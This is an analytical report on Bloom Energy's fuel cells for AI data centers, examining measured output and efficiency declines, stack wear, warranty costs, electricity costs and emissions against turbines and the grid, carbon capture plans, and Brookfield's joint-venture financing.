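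The results for output are the most consistent. In California, 97.4% of the monthly readings were below 95% of nameplate capacity. No project there averaged 95% over the period it was metered, and only two averaged more than 90%. Delaware's fleet fell short of 95% in 152 of its 156 months. Hunterbrook discarded some impossible readings, including a month at 6,432% of capacity, but keeping them barely changes California's median.

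A machine can produce less because its cells are worn, because its owner needs less power, or because technicians have taken it offline, and the readings don't distinguish between these causes. Low demand probably explains only part of the shortfall, since Bloom has acknowledged that customers mostly used the machines for steady power. The shortfalls were common across different owners and two countries, which is good evidence that a buyer of the older machines should not have planned on 95%.

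### Current readings and lifetime averages

All 37 New York systems in Hunterbrook's analysis fell below 46.9% efficiency on a higher heating value basis, the level in Bloom's older guarantees, after a median of 20 months. Later, 28 of them fell to 45.2%, the level at which Fresno's contract would require repair or replacement. Hunterbrook calculated that only one of the 37 was declining slowly enough to last five years.

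These readings each capture a point in time, however, while the guarantees usually apply to an average. Some of Bloom's older contracts did measure efficiency monthly. Hunterbrook says that a low monthly reading does not prove a breach of contract, but the difference between the two measures is large enough to also affect its conclusion about stack life.

Suppose a machine performs exactly as Bloom says it should, and its efficiency falls in a straight line over five years from 60% to 48% on the lower heating value, or from 54.2% to about 43.3% on the higher. Its efficiency on the higher heating value drops below 46.9% after about 40 months, while its average is still well above the guarantee. Most machines that perform as Bloom promises would therefore fail Hunterbrook's test at some point before their stacks were due for replacement.

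The New York systems did worse than this, but by less than the 20-month figure suggests. They lost 2.4 points a year, compared with about 2.2 for the machine in the example. The bigger difference is that they started about two points lower. Late metering could explain that, since a machine losing 2.4 points a year loses two points in ten months. Hunterbrook tried to allow for this by crediting every system with the full 538 days and adding back some efficiency for metering losses and extra equipment. It found that 30 of the 37 systems still fell below 46.9% within about four years, but the machine in the example would too.

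For a typical New York system, the average since installation can be estimated by extending the decline in a straight line:

average efficiency after t years = 52.0 − 1.2t

The average falls at half the rate of the current reading. It would drop below 46.9% after about four and a quarter years, and below the 45.2% repair threshold after more than five and a half. It would fall below Fresno's stricter guarantee of 48.8% in less than three years. New York meters each system for only about three years, so the longer estimates assume that the cells do not age faster after that.

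The New York data don't support a stack life as short as the roughly two years that Hunterbrook suggests they imply. New stacks would have raised the systems' efficiency, but 32 of the 37 were still below 46.9% when the records ended. The evidence better fits Bloom leaving aging stacks in place while customers bought more gas. In California, the median efficiency was still 47.9% in the fifth year. Some of those projects had probably received new stacks by then, which would also explain why their efficiency fell so slowly after the first year, but the state's data don't include replacements.

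Hunterbrook used the federal filings to calculate lifetime averages, which are a fairer test. Of the 126 plants, 82 (65%) averaged at least 46.9%. But about 60% of all the plants averaged 47.9% or less, so at least that many would have missed the 48.8% that Bloom guaranteed to Fresno. Hunterbrook also points out that new stacks raise a plant's average, so a plant can meet its guarantee while Bloom spends a lot on replacements.

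### Whether newer machines do better

Much of this equipment is old. In New York, 26 of the 37 systems date from 2017 or 2018, and most of the California records end in 2023. Bloom's case for AI data centers rests on newer machines, for which there is much less public data.

Delaware allows a direct comparison of older and newer stacks, because Bloom replaced the whole fleet there in 2019. Hunterbrook's figures suggest that the newer stacks lasted longer, although Hunterbrook concludes that they declined at the same rate as the old ones. The original fleet started at 52% efficiency (higher heating value) in the summer of 2012, fell below 46.9% in August 2014 and spent four years at around 44%. The replacements also started at about 52%, but took until 2023 to reach 47% and were back at roughly 49% in May 2025. Maintenance may account for some of the improvement. Output improved much less,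 and the newer fleet reached 95% in only two months, both just after the replacement.

The South Korean plants are the best evidence that the problem also affects newer machines. Two 15 MW plants, Yeongwol and Honam, opened in 2021, and in about three years their output fell from 95% or more of nameplate capacity to 77% and 78%. Bundang, an 8.35 MW plant from 2019, held up better, averaging about 95% in 2023 and 90% in the first half of 2026. The efficiency figures for Bukpyeong, the newest of the four, are less certain. Its starting efficiency of 58% on the higher heating value would nearly match the best figure on Bloom's data sheet, so the utility may have calculated it on the lower heating value.

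The most encouraging result comes from a system installed for the cable company Cablevision in New York in 2023. It averaged about 94% of its rated output and was running at 97% to 99% when the data ended in December 2025. This is a single system, less than three years old, and the two largest New York projects from 2020 ran at close to 80%. Bloom may have fixed the output problem in its latest machines, but confirming that would take several more years of readings from many more sites.

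Equinix kept buying fuel cells even though its nine reliably metered sites produced a median of 85% of nameplate capacity. POWER Magazine's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026) reports that its fuel cells total more than 100 MW after a decade. Equinix knows its machines far better than any outsider, so its purchases suggest that output of around 85% can be good enough for a customer that also has a grid connection, or one that badly needs the power.

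Sridhar said on a July 2026 call that about 80% of Bloom's orders came from repeat customers. Bloom's finance chief, Simon Edwards, said on the same call that "customer" in the company's filings can mean either the financier or the user of the electricity. The figure is therefore limited evidence of how well the fuel cells perform, since a financier may buy again to meet demand from new users rather than because the installed fuel cells have worked well.

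The customers who spoke to Hunterbrook were divided. One said that Bloom was complying with its contract and that the machines were saving it money. The operator of three projects on California dairy farms called them "fairly reliable" but would not buy more because of the price. A part-owner of a large New York installation said that stacks had failed well before five years and that Bloom had made a multimillion-dollar payment to compensate for low output, but provided no evidence of the payment.

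### What lower output means for a 100 MW site

A data center that relies entirely on fuel cells has to install enough of them to cover the shortfall. The capacity it needs is:

nameplate capacity = load / output as a share of nameplate capacity

A site with a steady load of 100 MW needs 105.3 MW of rated capacity, or 324 Energy Servers, if the machines deliver 95% of their rating. At 84%, the figure for California's median project, it needs 119 MW, or 367 Energy Servers. The 43 extra machines would cost about $70 million at roughly $5,000 per kilowatt, the price implied by Brookfield's first agreement.

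Even 119 MW might not be enough, because 84% is an average over several years and the load does not shrink as the cells age. If output fell to 80% before Bloom replaced the stacks, the site would need 125 MW, or 385 Energy Servers. Staggering the replacements would help, since the site would then always have a mix of new and old stacks. The site would also need spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance.

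If the operator planned for 95% and got 84%, the site would be short by nearly 12 MW. Payments under the guarantee might fall far short of the loss. On the October call that 董 reported, Sridhar quoted the head of Nvidia as saying that each quarter's delay costs a one-gigawatt data center $10 billion in revenue. Nvidia and Bloom both benefit from a high estimate. But even at a tenth of that rate, a 12 MW shortfall would cost almost $50 million a year, while Bloom paid $18 million for underperformance across its whole fleet in 2025. An operator with a grid connection could buy the missing power instead, which would cost far less.

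### Who pays when stacks wear out early

Bloom services its machines under contracts that can run for 10, 15 or 20 years. The customer pays for the service, but Bloom bears the cost of replacing stacks, so early wear reduces Bloom's profit first. Over 15 years, stacks need replacing twice if they last five years each and four times if they last three.

Lost efficiency also raises the customer's gas bill. At the gas price Bloom assumes for AI data centers, each percentage point lost costs a 100 MW site about $1.2 million a year. Under a guarantee based on cumulative efficiency, the customer gets no compensation until the average falls below the guaranteed level, which can take years if the fuel cells were highly efficient at first.

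Bloom's service business has become more profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, service revenue was $69.0 million and service costs were $56.1 million, a gross margin of 18.7%, up from 13.3% in the previous quarter and 9.3% a year earlier (Bloom Energy, 2026). Edwards put the margin at 22%, which probably excludes stock-based pay, and credited the fleet's performance, longer stack life and scale. The improvement had begun by the middle of 2025, since the third quarter of that year was the second in a row with a double-digit adjusted service margin (Bloom Energy, 2025).

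The margin would probably not be rising like this if stacks across the fleet were wearing out every two years. But Bloom's rapid growth also makes the margin look better. The company records service revenue evenly over a contract but records costs when they occur, so a new machine brings in fees for several years before it needs new stacks. Stack replacements for the many machines Bloom is selling in 2026 will not affect the margin until around the end of the decade, or sooner if the machines age quickly.

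The warranty figures are less favorable. Bloom's accrued warranty liability, the amount it has set aside for expected warranty and guarantee costs, rose from $20.0 million at the end of 2025 to $77.8 million on June 30, 2026. It grew by $18.4 million in the first quarter and $39.4 million in the second, compared with $1.7 million in the second quarter of 2025. Higher sales cannot explain the whole increase, because quarterly revenue grew by less than 40% over the same period while the liability nearly quadrupled. According to Hunterbrook, Bloom attributed higher guarantee costs to "the effects of fleet degradation" in its quarterly filing. Bloom's payments for underperformance were also rising, and totaled $8.4 million in the first quarter of 2026.

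Some of the new liability probably relates to recently sold machines. Edwards said Bloom subtracts guarantee costs from its service revenue. If Bloom had subtracted the whole second-quarter increase this way, service revenue before the deduction would have been about $108 million, nearly double the equivalent figure a year earlier. Service contracts are unlikely to have grown that fast, so Bloom probably charged part of the increase to product sales.

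Bloom can easily afford these sums for now. It made a net profit of $196 million in the second quarter and had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of June. But $25 billion of Brookfield financing could pay for about 5 GW of fuel cells, more than twice what Bloom had installed by December 2025. Bloom would have to service most or all of them.

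## How fuel cells compare with the grid, turbines and engines

A developer who needs hundreds of megawatts for an AI data center usually first asks the local utility for a grid connection. If the wait is too long, the developer can turn to alternatives, most of which burn gas. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from a large gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, which makes it the most efficient kind of gas plant in wide use. Smaller turbines, many of them adapted from jet engines, usually skip the steam stage. Gas engines use pistons, as truck engines do. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel but take up a lot of land.

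Large buyers often combine several of these power sources. AEP, a utility and one of Bloom's biggest customers, had secured about 13 GW of gas turbines for use through 2031 (Patel, 2026, *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google*). In October 2026 it announced a 702 MW Bloom plant near Cheyenne, Wyoming, for Google. The same week, it agreed to buy up to 1.6 GW of linear generators from Bloom's rival Mainspring (Howland, 2026, *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW*). These generators use gas to push magnets back and forth through copper coils. Google's Cheyenne site will also get up to 590 MW of grid service from the utility Black Hills, which will invest $1.8 billion in new gas generation.

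The best public figure for the cost of a large fuel cell installation comes from the Cheyenne plant. According to Williams (2026), in *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant*, AEP expects to spend about $4 billion, or $5,700 per kilowatt. In January, Reuters put AEP's purchase of the fuel cells at about $2.65 billion. If that order covers the 702 MW, the cells cost about $3,800 per kilowatt, and construction and other equipment account for the remaining third of the $4 billion.

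Prices for the alternatives are harder to estimate because they have been rising. The chief executive of the power company NextEra said in 2025 that the cost of a combined-cycle gas plant had risen from $785 per kilowatt in 2022 to $2,400. NextEra also sells wind and solar power, so it has some interest in making gas look expensive. The figures below for small turbines and engines predate some of the increases. They come from Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that prepares estimates for the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The solar figure is based on a 2025 study by the think tank Ember, which found that five or six gigawatts of panels and 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries could supply a steady gigawatt in Las Vegas 97% of the time.

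| Option | Time to power | Installed cost per kilowatt | Efficiency, higher heating value | Carbon dioxide, grams per kWh | Backup needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years in northern Virginia | Depends on the upgrades | Depends on the mix of plants | 367 (US average, 2023) | Batteries and diesel generators |
| Combined-cycle plant | 4 years or more for a new order | $2,400 (2025) | 54% | 338 | A spare unit or a grid connection |
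| Small gas turbines | Months if rented, often over a year if bought | About $1,600 (2023 prices) | 37% | 484 | Spare turbines |
| Gas engines | Often over a year | About $1,800 (2019 prices) | 41% | 440 | Spare engines |
| Solar with batteries | About 2 years | About $5,000 (2024 global prices) | No fuel | None in operation | Generators for cloudy spells |
| Bloom fuel cells | 2 months to 3 years | $5,700 (2026) | 54% new, 49% lifetime average | 334 new, 371 lifetime average | Spare modules |

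The backup column understates the risk of a pipeline failure, which would stop every gas option however many spare modules or turbines the site has. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, gas supplies failed as demand peaked. Diesel generators can run without the pipeline because their fuel is stored on site. Bloom's argument that fuel cells remove the need for backup generators therefore depends on how far the customer trusts the gas supply.

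Solar needs too much land for many sites. Turbomachinery Magazine (2024) puts the density of Bloom's installations at 100 MW per acre, so a gigawatt of fuel cells would fit on about ten acres. A steady gigawatt of solar power would need roughly 30,000 acres of panels.

### The queues for the grid and for turbines

Proposed plants totaling 2,300 GW are in the queue to connect to the American grid. For each one, the grid operator studies the effect on nearby lines and substations, then assigns the developer a share of the cost of upgrades. Developers who find their share too high drop out, which changes the results for everyone behind them, so the operator must repeat some of the studies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks these queues, found that only 13% of the capacity that entered them between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

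A data center that wants to draw power goes through a separate process, but it faces similar studies and may need the same substations. Dominion, the utility that serves the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that new large sites might wait up to seven years. In Texas, requests from large users passed 200 GW in late 2025, more than twice the state grid's record demand. Many of those requests are speculative, and some developers file in several places for one project, but utilities still have to process the applications.

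GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 GW and was expanding its factories to make about 20 GW a year, so filling them would take about four years at that rate. The makers can't expand quickly because only a few foundries cast the blades for the hottest part of a turbine. The makers are also wary of expanding because a similar boom collapsed in the early 2000s and left them with idle factories. Bloom's annual report describes multi-year waits for engines too, though Bloom benefits if customers believe this.

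Renting turbines can make the wait much shorter, so Bloom is not the only fast option. In 2024 xAI built its first large data center, in Memphis, in 122 days, using truck-mounted gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. But rental turbines are scarce, inefficient and often unpopular with neighbors, and xAI's led to a long dispute over air permits.

### What Bloom's 55 days covered

In July 2025, Bloom Energy (2025) promised Oracle on-site power "for an entire data center within 90 days". Converge Digest reports that Bloom completed the deployment in 55 days. On the October 2026 call covered by 董, Sridhar said the site was in Utah.

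The companies don't appear to have published the capacity of that installation, so the 55-day figure is hard to apply to other sites. A 10 MW site needs 31 Energy Servers, and a 1 GW site needs a hundred times as many. Bloom's quarterly product revenue first passed $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the price AEP seems to have paid, that would buy a little under 300 MW, so Bloom could not deliver a gigawatt in 55 days even if it shipped to nobody else.

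The count also leaves out most of what happens before the machines arrive, including choosing the site, securing a gas supply, agreeing on a contract and getting permits. Bloom may also have had the machines in stock. Sridhar's account of a later project, for the AI cloud company Nebius in New Jersey, is more useful because it starts earlier. Planning approval for the fuel cells came within three months of the contract, and the first power was ready two months after that, so the first part of the supply took about five months.

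Sridhar also told investors that Bloom's machines need no air pollution permit, but this can't be true everywhere, because Williams lists air quality among the approvals that the Cheyenne plant will need. The city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed against the permit for a 72.9 MW AEP fuel cell plant that will serve Amazon's cloud business. It withdrew the appeal only in September 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *Hydrogen Fuel Cell News*, 22 months after AEP announced its first 100 MW order from Bloom.

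The Cheyenne plant will take about three years to reach full capacity. AEP exercised its option to buy the fuel cells in early January 2026, and ServerNews' *Google заключила 20-летний договор на закупку 702 МВт энергии топливных элементов Bloom* (2026) gives the end of 2028 as the date for full capacity. It may take that long partly because the plant includes carbon capture, which Bloom's other projects don't, or because the data center doesn't need all the power sooner. Even so, the wait for fuel cells at this size is close to that for some turbines.

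### The $10 billion quarter

The strongest commercial argument for fuel cells is that waiting for power costs a data center more than the fuel cells do. As evidence, Sridhar cited the Nvidia chief's figure on the October 2026 call that a 1 GW data center loses $10 billion for each quarter it is late. He added that a 100 MW site would lose $1 billion.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's CEO, had made the remark in Berlin the day before. He resigned in November (Vincent, 2026, *Jensen Huang Resigns as NVIDIA CEO*). According to 中国证券报's *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026), a data center that earns $40 billion a year would miss $10 billion by opening three months late. The $40 billion is an assumption. Huang also put the cost of building such a site at about $50 billion, so the site would have to bring in 80% of its construction cost every year.

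Huang offered that number to sell a data center in shipping containers, not to describe the wait for electricity. Nvidia and its partners assemble and test the data center in a factory, which McHugh (2026), in *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector*, describes as cutting the set-up time from months to days. Nvidia's figure is as little as 14 days instead of six months, but only where power, cooling and network connections are already in place. Huang's argument also applies to power, since a computer without electricity earns nothing.

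Contracts for computing suggest a lower figure. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW of capacity, which is roughly $13 billion a year per gigawatt, or $3.3 billion a quarter. Huang's $40 billion might be what an AI company could earn by selling the output of its models, while OpenAI is paying Oracle only for the computers that run them. The owner of the building and the power plant would probably receive the smaller amount.

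Revenue also overstates the loss, because a late data center saves some running costs and may still earn the money afterward. The cost of idle equipment is a better measure. Suppose $35 billion of the $50 billion is spent on computers that last five years, and investors want an 8% annual return on the whole amount. Each idle quarter then costs about $1.75 billion in depreciation and $1 billion in financing, or $2.75 billion in total. A developer who hears about the delay early enough to postpone buying the computers would lose much less.

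### What a kilowatt-hour costs

There are few independent estimates of what electricity from fuel cells costs. In 2018, the investment bank Lazard put it at about 10 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but it has since dropped fuel cells from its annual cost comparison, a standard reference. The 2025 edition puts combined-cycle gas plants at 4.8 to 10.9 cents. American industrial customers paid an average of about 8 cents for grid power in 2024. A 2024 study by Baranko and colleagues, *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, estimated 8.6 cents for an off-grid data center running on gas turbines, 9.3 cents if solar supplied 44% of its electricity, and 10.9 cents if solar supplied 90%.

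These estimates use different years and assumptions, so they don't line up neatly. Applying one formula to all the gas options gives a fairer comparison:

cost per kWh = (10% × installed cost per kW) / 7,884 hours + gas price × heat rate + upkeep

The 10% yearly charge pays off the plant over 20 years with a return of about 8%, and 7,884 hours is 90% of a year. The heat rate for fuel cells is the lifetime average of 6,990 Btu. Upkeep is the least reliable input. Bloom's service revenue in the second quarter of 2026, spread over its installed fleet, suggests about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel cells. The figures of half a cent for a combined-cycle plant and one cent for small turbines and engines are assumptions.

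| Option | Cents per kWh, gas at $4 per million Btu | Cents per kWh, gas at $9.50 per million Btu |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | 12.0 | 15.9 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Small gas turbines | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Gas engines | 6.6 | 11.2 |

The lower gas price suits a site near cheap supply, and the higher one is the price Bloom assumes for an AI data center. Fuel cells are the most expensive option in both columns, mainly because of their purchase price, which accounts for 7.2 of the 12 cents. Sridhar acknowledged to Axios that Bloom's machines cost more up front but said that fuel costs were comparable. The heat rates support his claim about fuel, since over their lives fuel cells need about 10% more gas than a new combined-cycle plant and 23% less than small turbines. But even at $9.50 gas, the fuel savings over small turbines are only 2 cents, less than half the difference in purchase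 cost.

The table is somewhat unfair to Bloom, because buyers of turbines and engines may need more spare capacity than the formula allows for. If a site bought 30% more turbines than it needed, its electricity would cost about 0.6 cents more. Fuel cells need spares too, and allowing for the output measured in California (84% of nameplate capacity) would add half a cent to the cost of their electricity.

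Bloom argues that wiring matters more than any of this. Sridhar told investors that a 1 GW data center would save over $5 billion in its first five years by using 800-volt direct current. That is more than $1 billion a year, or over 11 cents for every kilowatt-hour the site uses, nearly the whole cost of the electricity. Wasting less power can't save that much, so most of the savings must come from cheaper equipment or from fitting in more computers. Other suppliers can also provide 800-volt power through a converter, so only part of the savings would come from using fuel cells.

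At $4 gas, a 1 GW data center would pay about $520 million a year more for fuel cells than for a combined-cycle plant. Over 20 years, at the same 8% return, this premium has a present value of about $5 billion. With idle equipment costing $2.75 billion a quarter, fuel cells would make up for the premium if they arrived a little under six months sooner. On Huang's assumptions, less than seven weeks would be enough. A developer facing a four-year wait for a large turbine can therefore easily justify the premium.

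The choice is much closer when the developer can get engines or small turbines. They produce power for about 5 cents less than fuel cells, so Bloom has to deliver several months sooner or offer another advantage, such as less noise or easier permitting. Michael Thomas, whose firm Cleanview tracks the market, told Axios that hyperscalers will pay more for Bloom because "All that matters is speed to power." Cleanview found that about a third of the new power capacity planned for data centers would bypass the grid, up from almost none a year earlier. Those plans include turbines and engines as well as fuel cells.

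The shortage might ease in five years, but Google's contract at Cheyenne lasts 20. A buyer who signs for that long would then keep paying for speed well after it stopped mattering. Sridhar has said that Bloom's first shipments to Texas, which he described as one of the states with the cheapest electricity, show that its fuel cells compete on cost. But a customer there may equally be paying to avoid the queue for a grid connection.

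### Carbon dioxide from new and aged cells

A fuel cell turns all the carbon in its gas into carbon dioxide, so its emissions depend only on how much gas it uses. A million Btu of natural gas contains about 14.5 kilograms of carbon. Each kilogram of carbon combines with oxygen to make 3.67 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which gives 53.06 kilograms per million Btu, the factor that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses. So:

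grams of CO₂ per kWh = heat rate (Btu per kWh) × 0.05306

Methane that escapes from wells and pipelines adds to the emissions of any gas plant. Alvarez and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 2.3% of the gas produced in the United States leaks from the supply chain. Over a century, a ton of methane from fossil fuels warms the climate about 30 times as much as a ton of carbon dioxide, so leakage at that rate raises a plant's emissions by about a quarter.

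| Source of electricity | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | CO₂, grams per kWh | With methane leakage, grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cell, new | 6,295 | 334 | 416 |
| Fuel cell, lifetime average | 6,990 | 371 | 462 |
| Fuel cell, just before new stacks | 7,870 | 418 | 520 |
| New combined-cycle plant | 6,370 | 338 | 421 |
| Gas engine | 8,295 | 440 | 548 |
| Small gas turbine | 9,124 | 484 | 603 |
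| US grid average, 2023 | Not applicable | 367 | About 410 |

The third row assumes that efficiency declines in a straight line to 48% on the lower heating value. All the fuel cell rows use Bloom's numbers. The New York systems in Hunterbrook's data started at 52% efficiency on the higher heating value and emitted 348 grams, slightly more than a new combined-cycle plant.

A new fuel cell performs about as well as a new combined-cycle plant. Both lose efficiency with age, but the combined-cycle plant usually loses only a few percent, so the fuel cell does about 10% worse over its life. If the plant is far away, losses on power lines reduce that gap by up to half. Fuel cells clearly outperform the small turbines and engines that most developers would otherwise install on site. Engines compare even worse than the table shows because some of their methane passes through unburned, while a solid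 oxide system burns the fuel its cells leave unused.

The comparison with the grid depends on where the data center is. The EIA's average of 0.81 pounds (367 grams) per kilowatt-hour includes nuclear, wind and solar plants, which would mostly run whether or not anyone built the data center. A new load on the grid tends to make gas and coal plants run more, so the emissions it adds per kilowatt-hour are initially higher than the average. But the grid may get cleaner over the next 20 years, while a fuel cell running on natural gas won't.

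Bloom compares its fuel cells with the dirtier baseline, existing grid power rather than new gas plants. When AEP made its first large order, Turbomachinery Magazine repeated the claim that the fuel cells would emit 34% less carbon dioxide than the generation they displaced on PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. If a new fuel cell emits 334 grams per kilowatt-hour, the claim implies that the displaced generation emits about 506 grams, which is more than a small gas turbine and about 50% more than a new combined-cycle plant. The displaced generation must include a good deal of coal power. The claim may be right for a data center that would otherwise have used PJM's existing plants, but it doesn't apply to one choosing between fuel cells and a new gas plant.

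### Air pollution, water and the word "clean"

Fuel cells have a much stronger case on local air pollution. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. In gas plants, most of them form when nitrogen and oxygen in the air react in a very hot flame. A fuel cell at 800 °C is too cool to form much of them. Bloom's 2016 data sheet lists 0.0017 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, which would be about 0.7 metric tons a year from a 100 MW site. Small turbines with good catalytic controls would emit about 33 metric tons, and turbines without them several times as much.

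For Project Jupiter, an AI data center campus in New Mexico, Oracle (2026) says that fuel cells will emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than the turbines it had planned. The figures above imply a 98% reduction, so the data sheet may describe a best case, or the planned turbines may have been unusually clean. Either reduction is large, and it mostly benefits the neighbors. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, singled out this advantage in the state's 2026 energy plan, in a passage that Sridhar read to investors.

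How much water fuel cells save depends on what they replace. A combined-cycle plant with cooling towers evaporates around 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, or 175 million gallons a year at 100 MW, while one with dry cooling uses almost none. Most small turbine and engine designs use little water. Water savings from the data center's own cooling system would be the same with any power source. Oracle plans a closed-loop system at Jupiter, and Google's Wyoming site will use air cooling, according to Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system*.

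Bloom called its power for Oracle "clean" in July 2025. That is a reasonable description for nitrogen oxides but not for carbon dioxide, because a 100 MW site would emit about 325,000 metric tons a year at the lifetime average, about as much per kilowatt-hour as the American grid. Oracle's announcement for Jupiter uses "cleaner", which is more defensible because it compares fuel cells with the gas turbines and diesel generators they replace. Oracle's *Powering AI Data Centers* (2026), which Bloom wrote, promises that fuel cells "reduce emissions, water usage, and noise". That is also true compared with small turbines, but aged fuel cells do not reduce carbon dioxide emissions compared with a new combined-cycle plant.

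Bloom's fuel cells can run on biogas or hydrogen, which would change the result. But Axios describes these fuels as limited and expensive, and a gigawatt-scale site would need enormous quantities.

### Capturing the carbon dioxide

Carbon capture could cut emissions more than a change of fuel, and the chemistry of the solid oxide cell makes capture easier. A gas turbine takes in far more air than it needs to burn its fuel, so carbon dioxide makes up only about 4% of its exhaust. Plants usually extract the carbon dioxide by passing the exhaust through a liquid that absorbs it, then heating the liquid to release it. Sargent & Lundy's estimates for the EIA imply that a combined-cycle plant needs about 11% more gas per kilowatt-hour to capture 90% of its emissions this way.

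In a fuel cell, the electrolyte keeps nitrogen out of the fuel, so the gas leaving the anode is mostly steam and carbon dioxide, with some unused hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Cooling the gas condenses the steam, and if the cells have used 85% of the fuel, roughly 60% of what remains is carbon dioxide. The plant then has to either separate the leftover fuel and return it to the cells or burn it in pure oxygen. After that, it can dry the carbon dioxide and compress it for a pipeline. Compression takes about 0.1 kilowatt-hour per kilogram, or nearly 4% of the plant's output, and purification takes more.

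An ordinary solid oxide system loses most of this advantage because it burns leftover fuel in the spent cathode air to stay hot, which mixes nitrogen back in. A plant designed for carbon capture has to keep the fuel and air exhaust streams separate and recover the heat another way, so owners of existing Energy Servers can't capture the carbon dioxide just by piping away the exhaust.

AEP plans to capture carbon dioxide from up to 700 MW of fuel cells at Cheyenne, which Sridhar called the first project of its kind. The plant would produce about 2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Google has made capture part of its public case for the data center. *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026) promotes "innovative carbon capture" alongside the $17 billion investment, and *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming* (Bleizeffer, 2026)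 reports it as a promise. AEP more cautiously presents the low emissions as an objective. According to Williams, it has not disclosed the capture technology, the share of carbon dioxide it will capture, or the arrangements for transport and storage. The carbon dioxide would likely go to a storage hub in southeastern Wyoming developed by the pipeline company Tallgrass, one of Google's partners.

AEP says it aims for nearly zero emissions over the whole life cycle. If the plant captured 90% of its carbon dioxide, about 37 grams per kilowatt-hour would still escape, and methane leakage at 2.3% would add the equivalent of 91 grams before the gas reached Cheyenne. The total of 128 grams would be about a third of the US grid average, but getting close to zero would also require gas from a supplier with very low leakage.

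For 12 years, a federal tax credit gives a plant's owner $85 for each metric ton of carbon dioxide the plant stores permanently. At 90% capture, the credit is worth about 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour to a fuel cell plant, nearly half its cost disadvantage against a combined-cycle plant without capture. The owner would have to pay for the capture equipment, pipeline and storage out of the credit. The reported $4 billion for Cheyenne isn't broken down, so it's unclear whether it includes them.

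Sridhar told investors that combustion offers no economical, scalable route to carbon capture, and that the market could be worth more than $1 trillion to Bloom. Google's purchases contradict the first claim, at least in showing that customers will try capture with combustion. Google's *Our first carbon capture and storage project* announces an agreement to support a conventional gas plant with capture, of about 400 MW, in Illinois. *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts Google's carbon capture at 1 GW, which may combine the two plants. If both are built, they will provide the first direct comparison of the cost of capture on a fuel cell and on a turbine.

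## How Brookfield's money reaches Bloom

According to Bloom Energy's annual report, most companies that use its fuel cells prefer to pay for the electricity rather than buy the machines, so Bloom sells the machines to an investor, who charges the user. Since August 2025, that investor has often been a joint venture in which Brookfield owns most of the equity and Bloom has a small stake. In the last quarter of 2025, about three-quarters of Bloom's revenue came from these ventures.

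Airlines get many of their planes in a similar way, from leasing companies. But here the manufacturer owns part of its biggest buyer, which has led critics to call the financing circular.

### One purchase, from contract to repayment

A data center operator can sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to pay a set price per kilowatt-hour for power from fuel cells that someone else owns. Bloom also offers capacity agreements and leases, under which the operator makes fixed payments instead. Bloom typically finds both the operator and the investor, leads the negotiations, obtains the permits and oversees construction.

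A joint venture then buys the fuel cells. At $3,775 per kilowatt, the price AEP seems to have paid, they would cost about $378 million. Brookfield, its co-investors and lenders supply nearly all the money, and Bloom contributes a few million dollars. Bloom records the $378 million as product revenue when the venture takes control of the fuel cells, which can happen before they produce any power. It records installation revenue separately as the work progresses.

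Once the fuel cells are running, the operator pays the venture, which repays its lenders and then its owners. Bloom collects service fees as long as it maintains the machines. At about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the fees would come to $16 million a year for a 100 MW site. Bloom also receives its share of the venture's distributions to its owners.

Bloom therefore gets most of its money near the start, while the venture may have to wait 20 years to collect all of its own. The venture bears most of the risk that the user leaves early. Under a power purchase agreement, it also loses income if the machines produce too little. Suppose Brookfield priced a 20-year agreement to earn 8% a year, expecting output of 95% of nameplate capacity. If the machines delivered 84%, the median for California projects, the return would fall to about 6.4%. Bloom's performance guarantees might cover part of the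 difference, but all are capped. At the end of 2025, the most Bloom could still owe under all its guarantees was $480.7 million.

### Bloom's stake in the joint ventures

The two companies completed their framework in August 2025, two months before they announced it. Bloom Energy's quarterly report for that period includes terms missing from the October announcement. The $5 billion ceiling covers five years. A project qualifies if it meets agreed investment and contract criteria, or if Brookfield approves it anyway. Brookfield has exclusivity over certain types of Bloom projects, although Bloom is only the "preferred" supplier to Brookfield's own sites. Brookfield also periodically reviews Bloom's list of future projects. Because this gives it inside information, Brookfield and some of its affiliates have agreed not to own or trade Bloom's shares.

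For projects shorter than five years, Bloom can hold up to 9.9% of the equity. Longer projects have a second limit:

Bloom's largest contribution = the smaller of (9.9% × equity) and (2% × total investment)

If the venture in the example borrowed 60% of the $378 million, it would need $151 million of equity. The first limit on Bloom's contribution would be $15 million and the second $7.6 million, so Bloom could provide at most 5% of the equity. In these longer projects, Bloom also has the right to sell its stake back to Brookfield's fund at a set rate of return. That makes the stake more like a loan than an investment that depends on the project's success, and it gives Brookfield little assurance that Bloom expects the machines to last.

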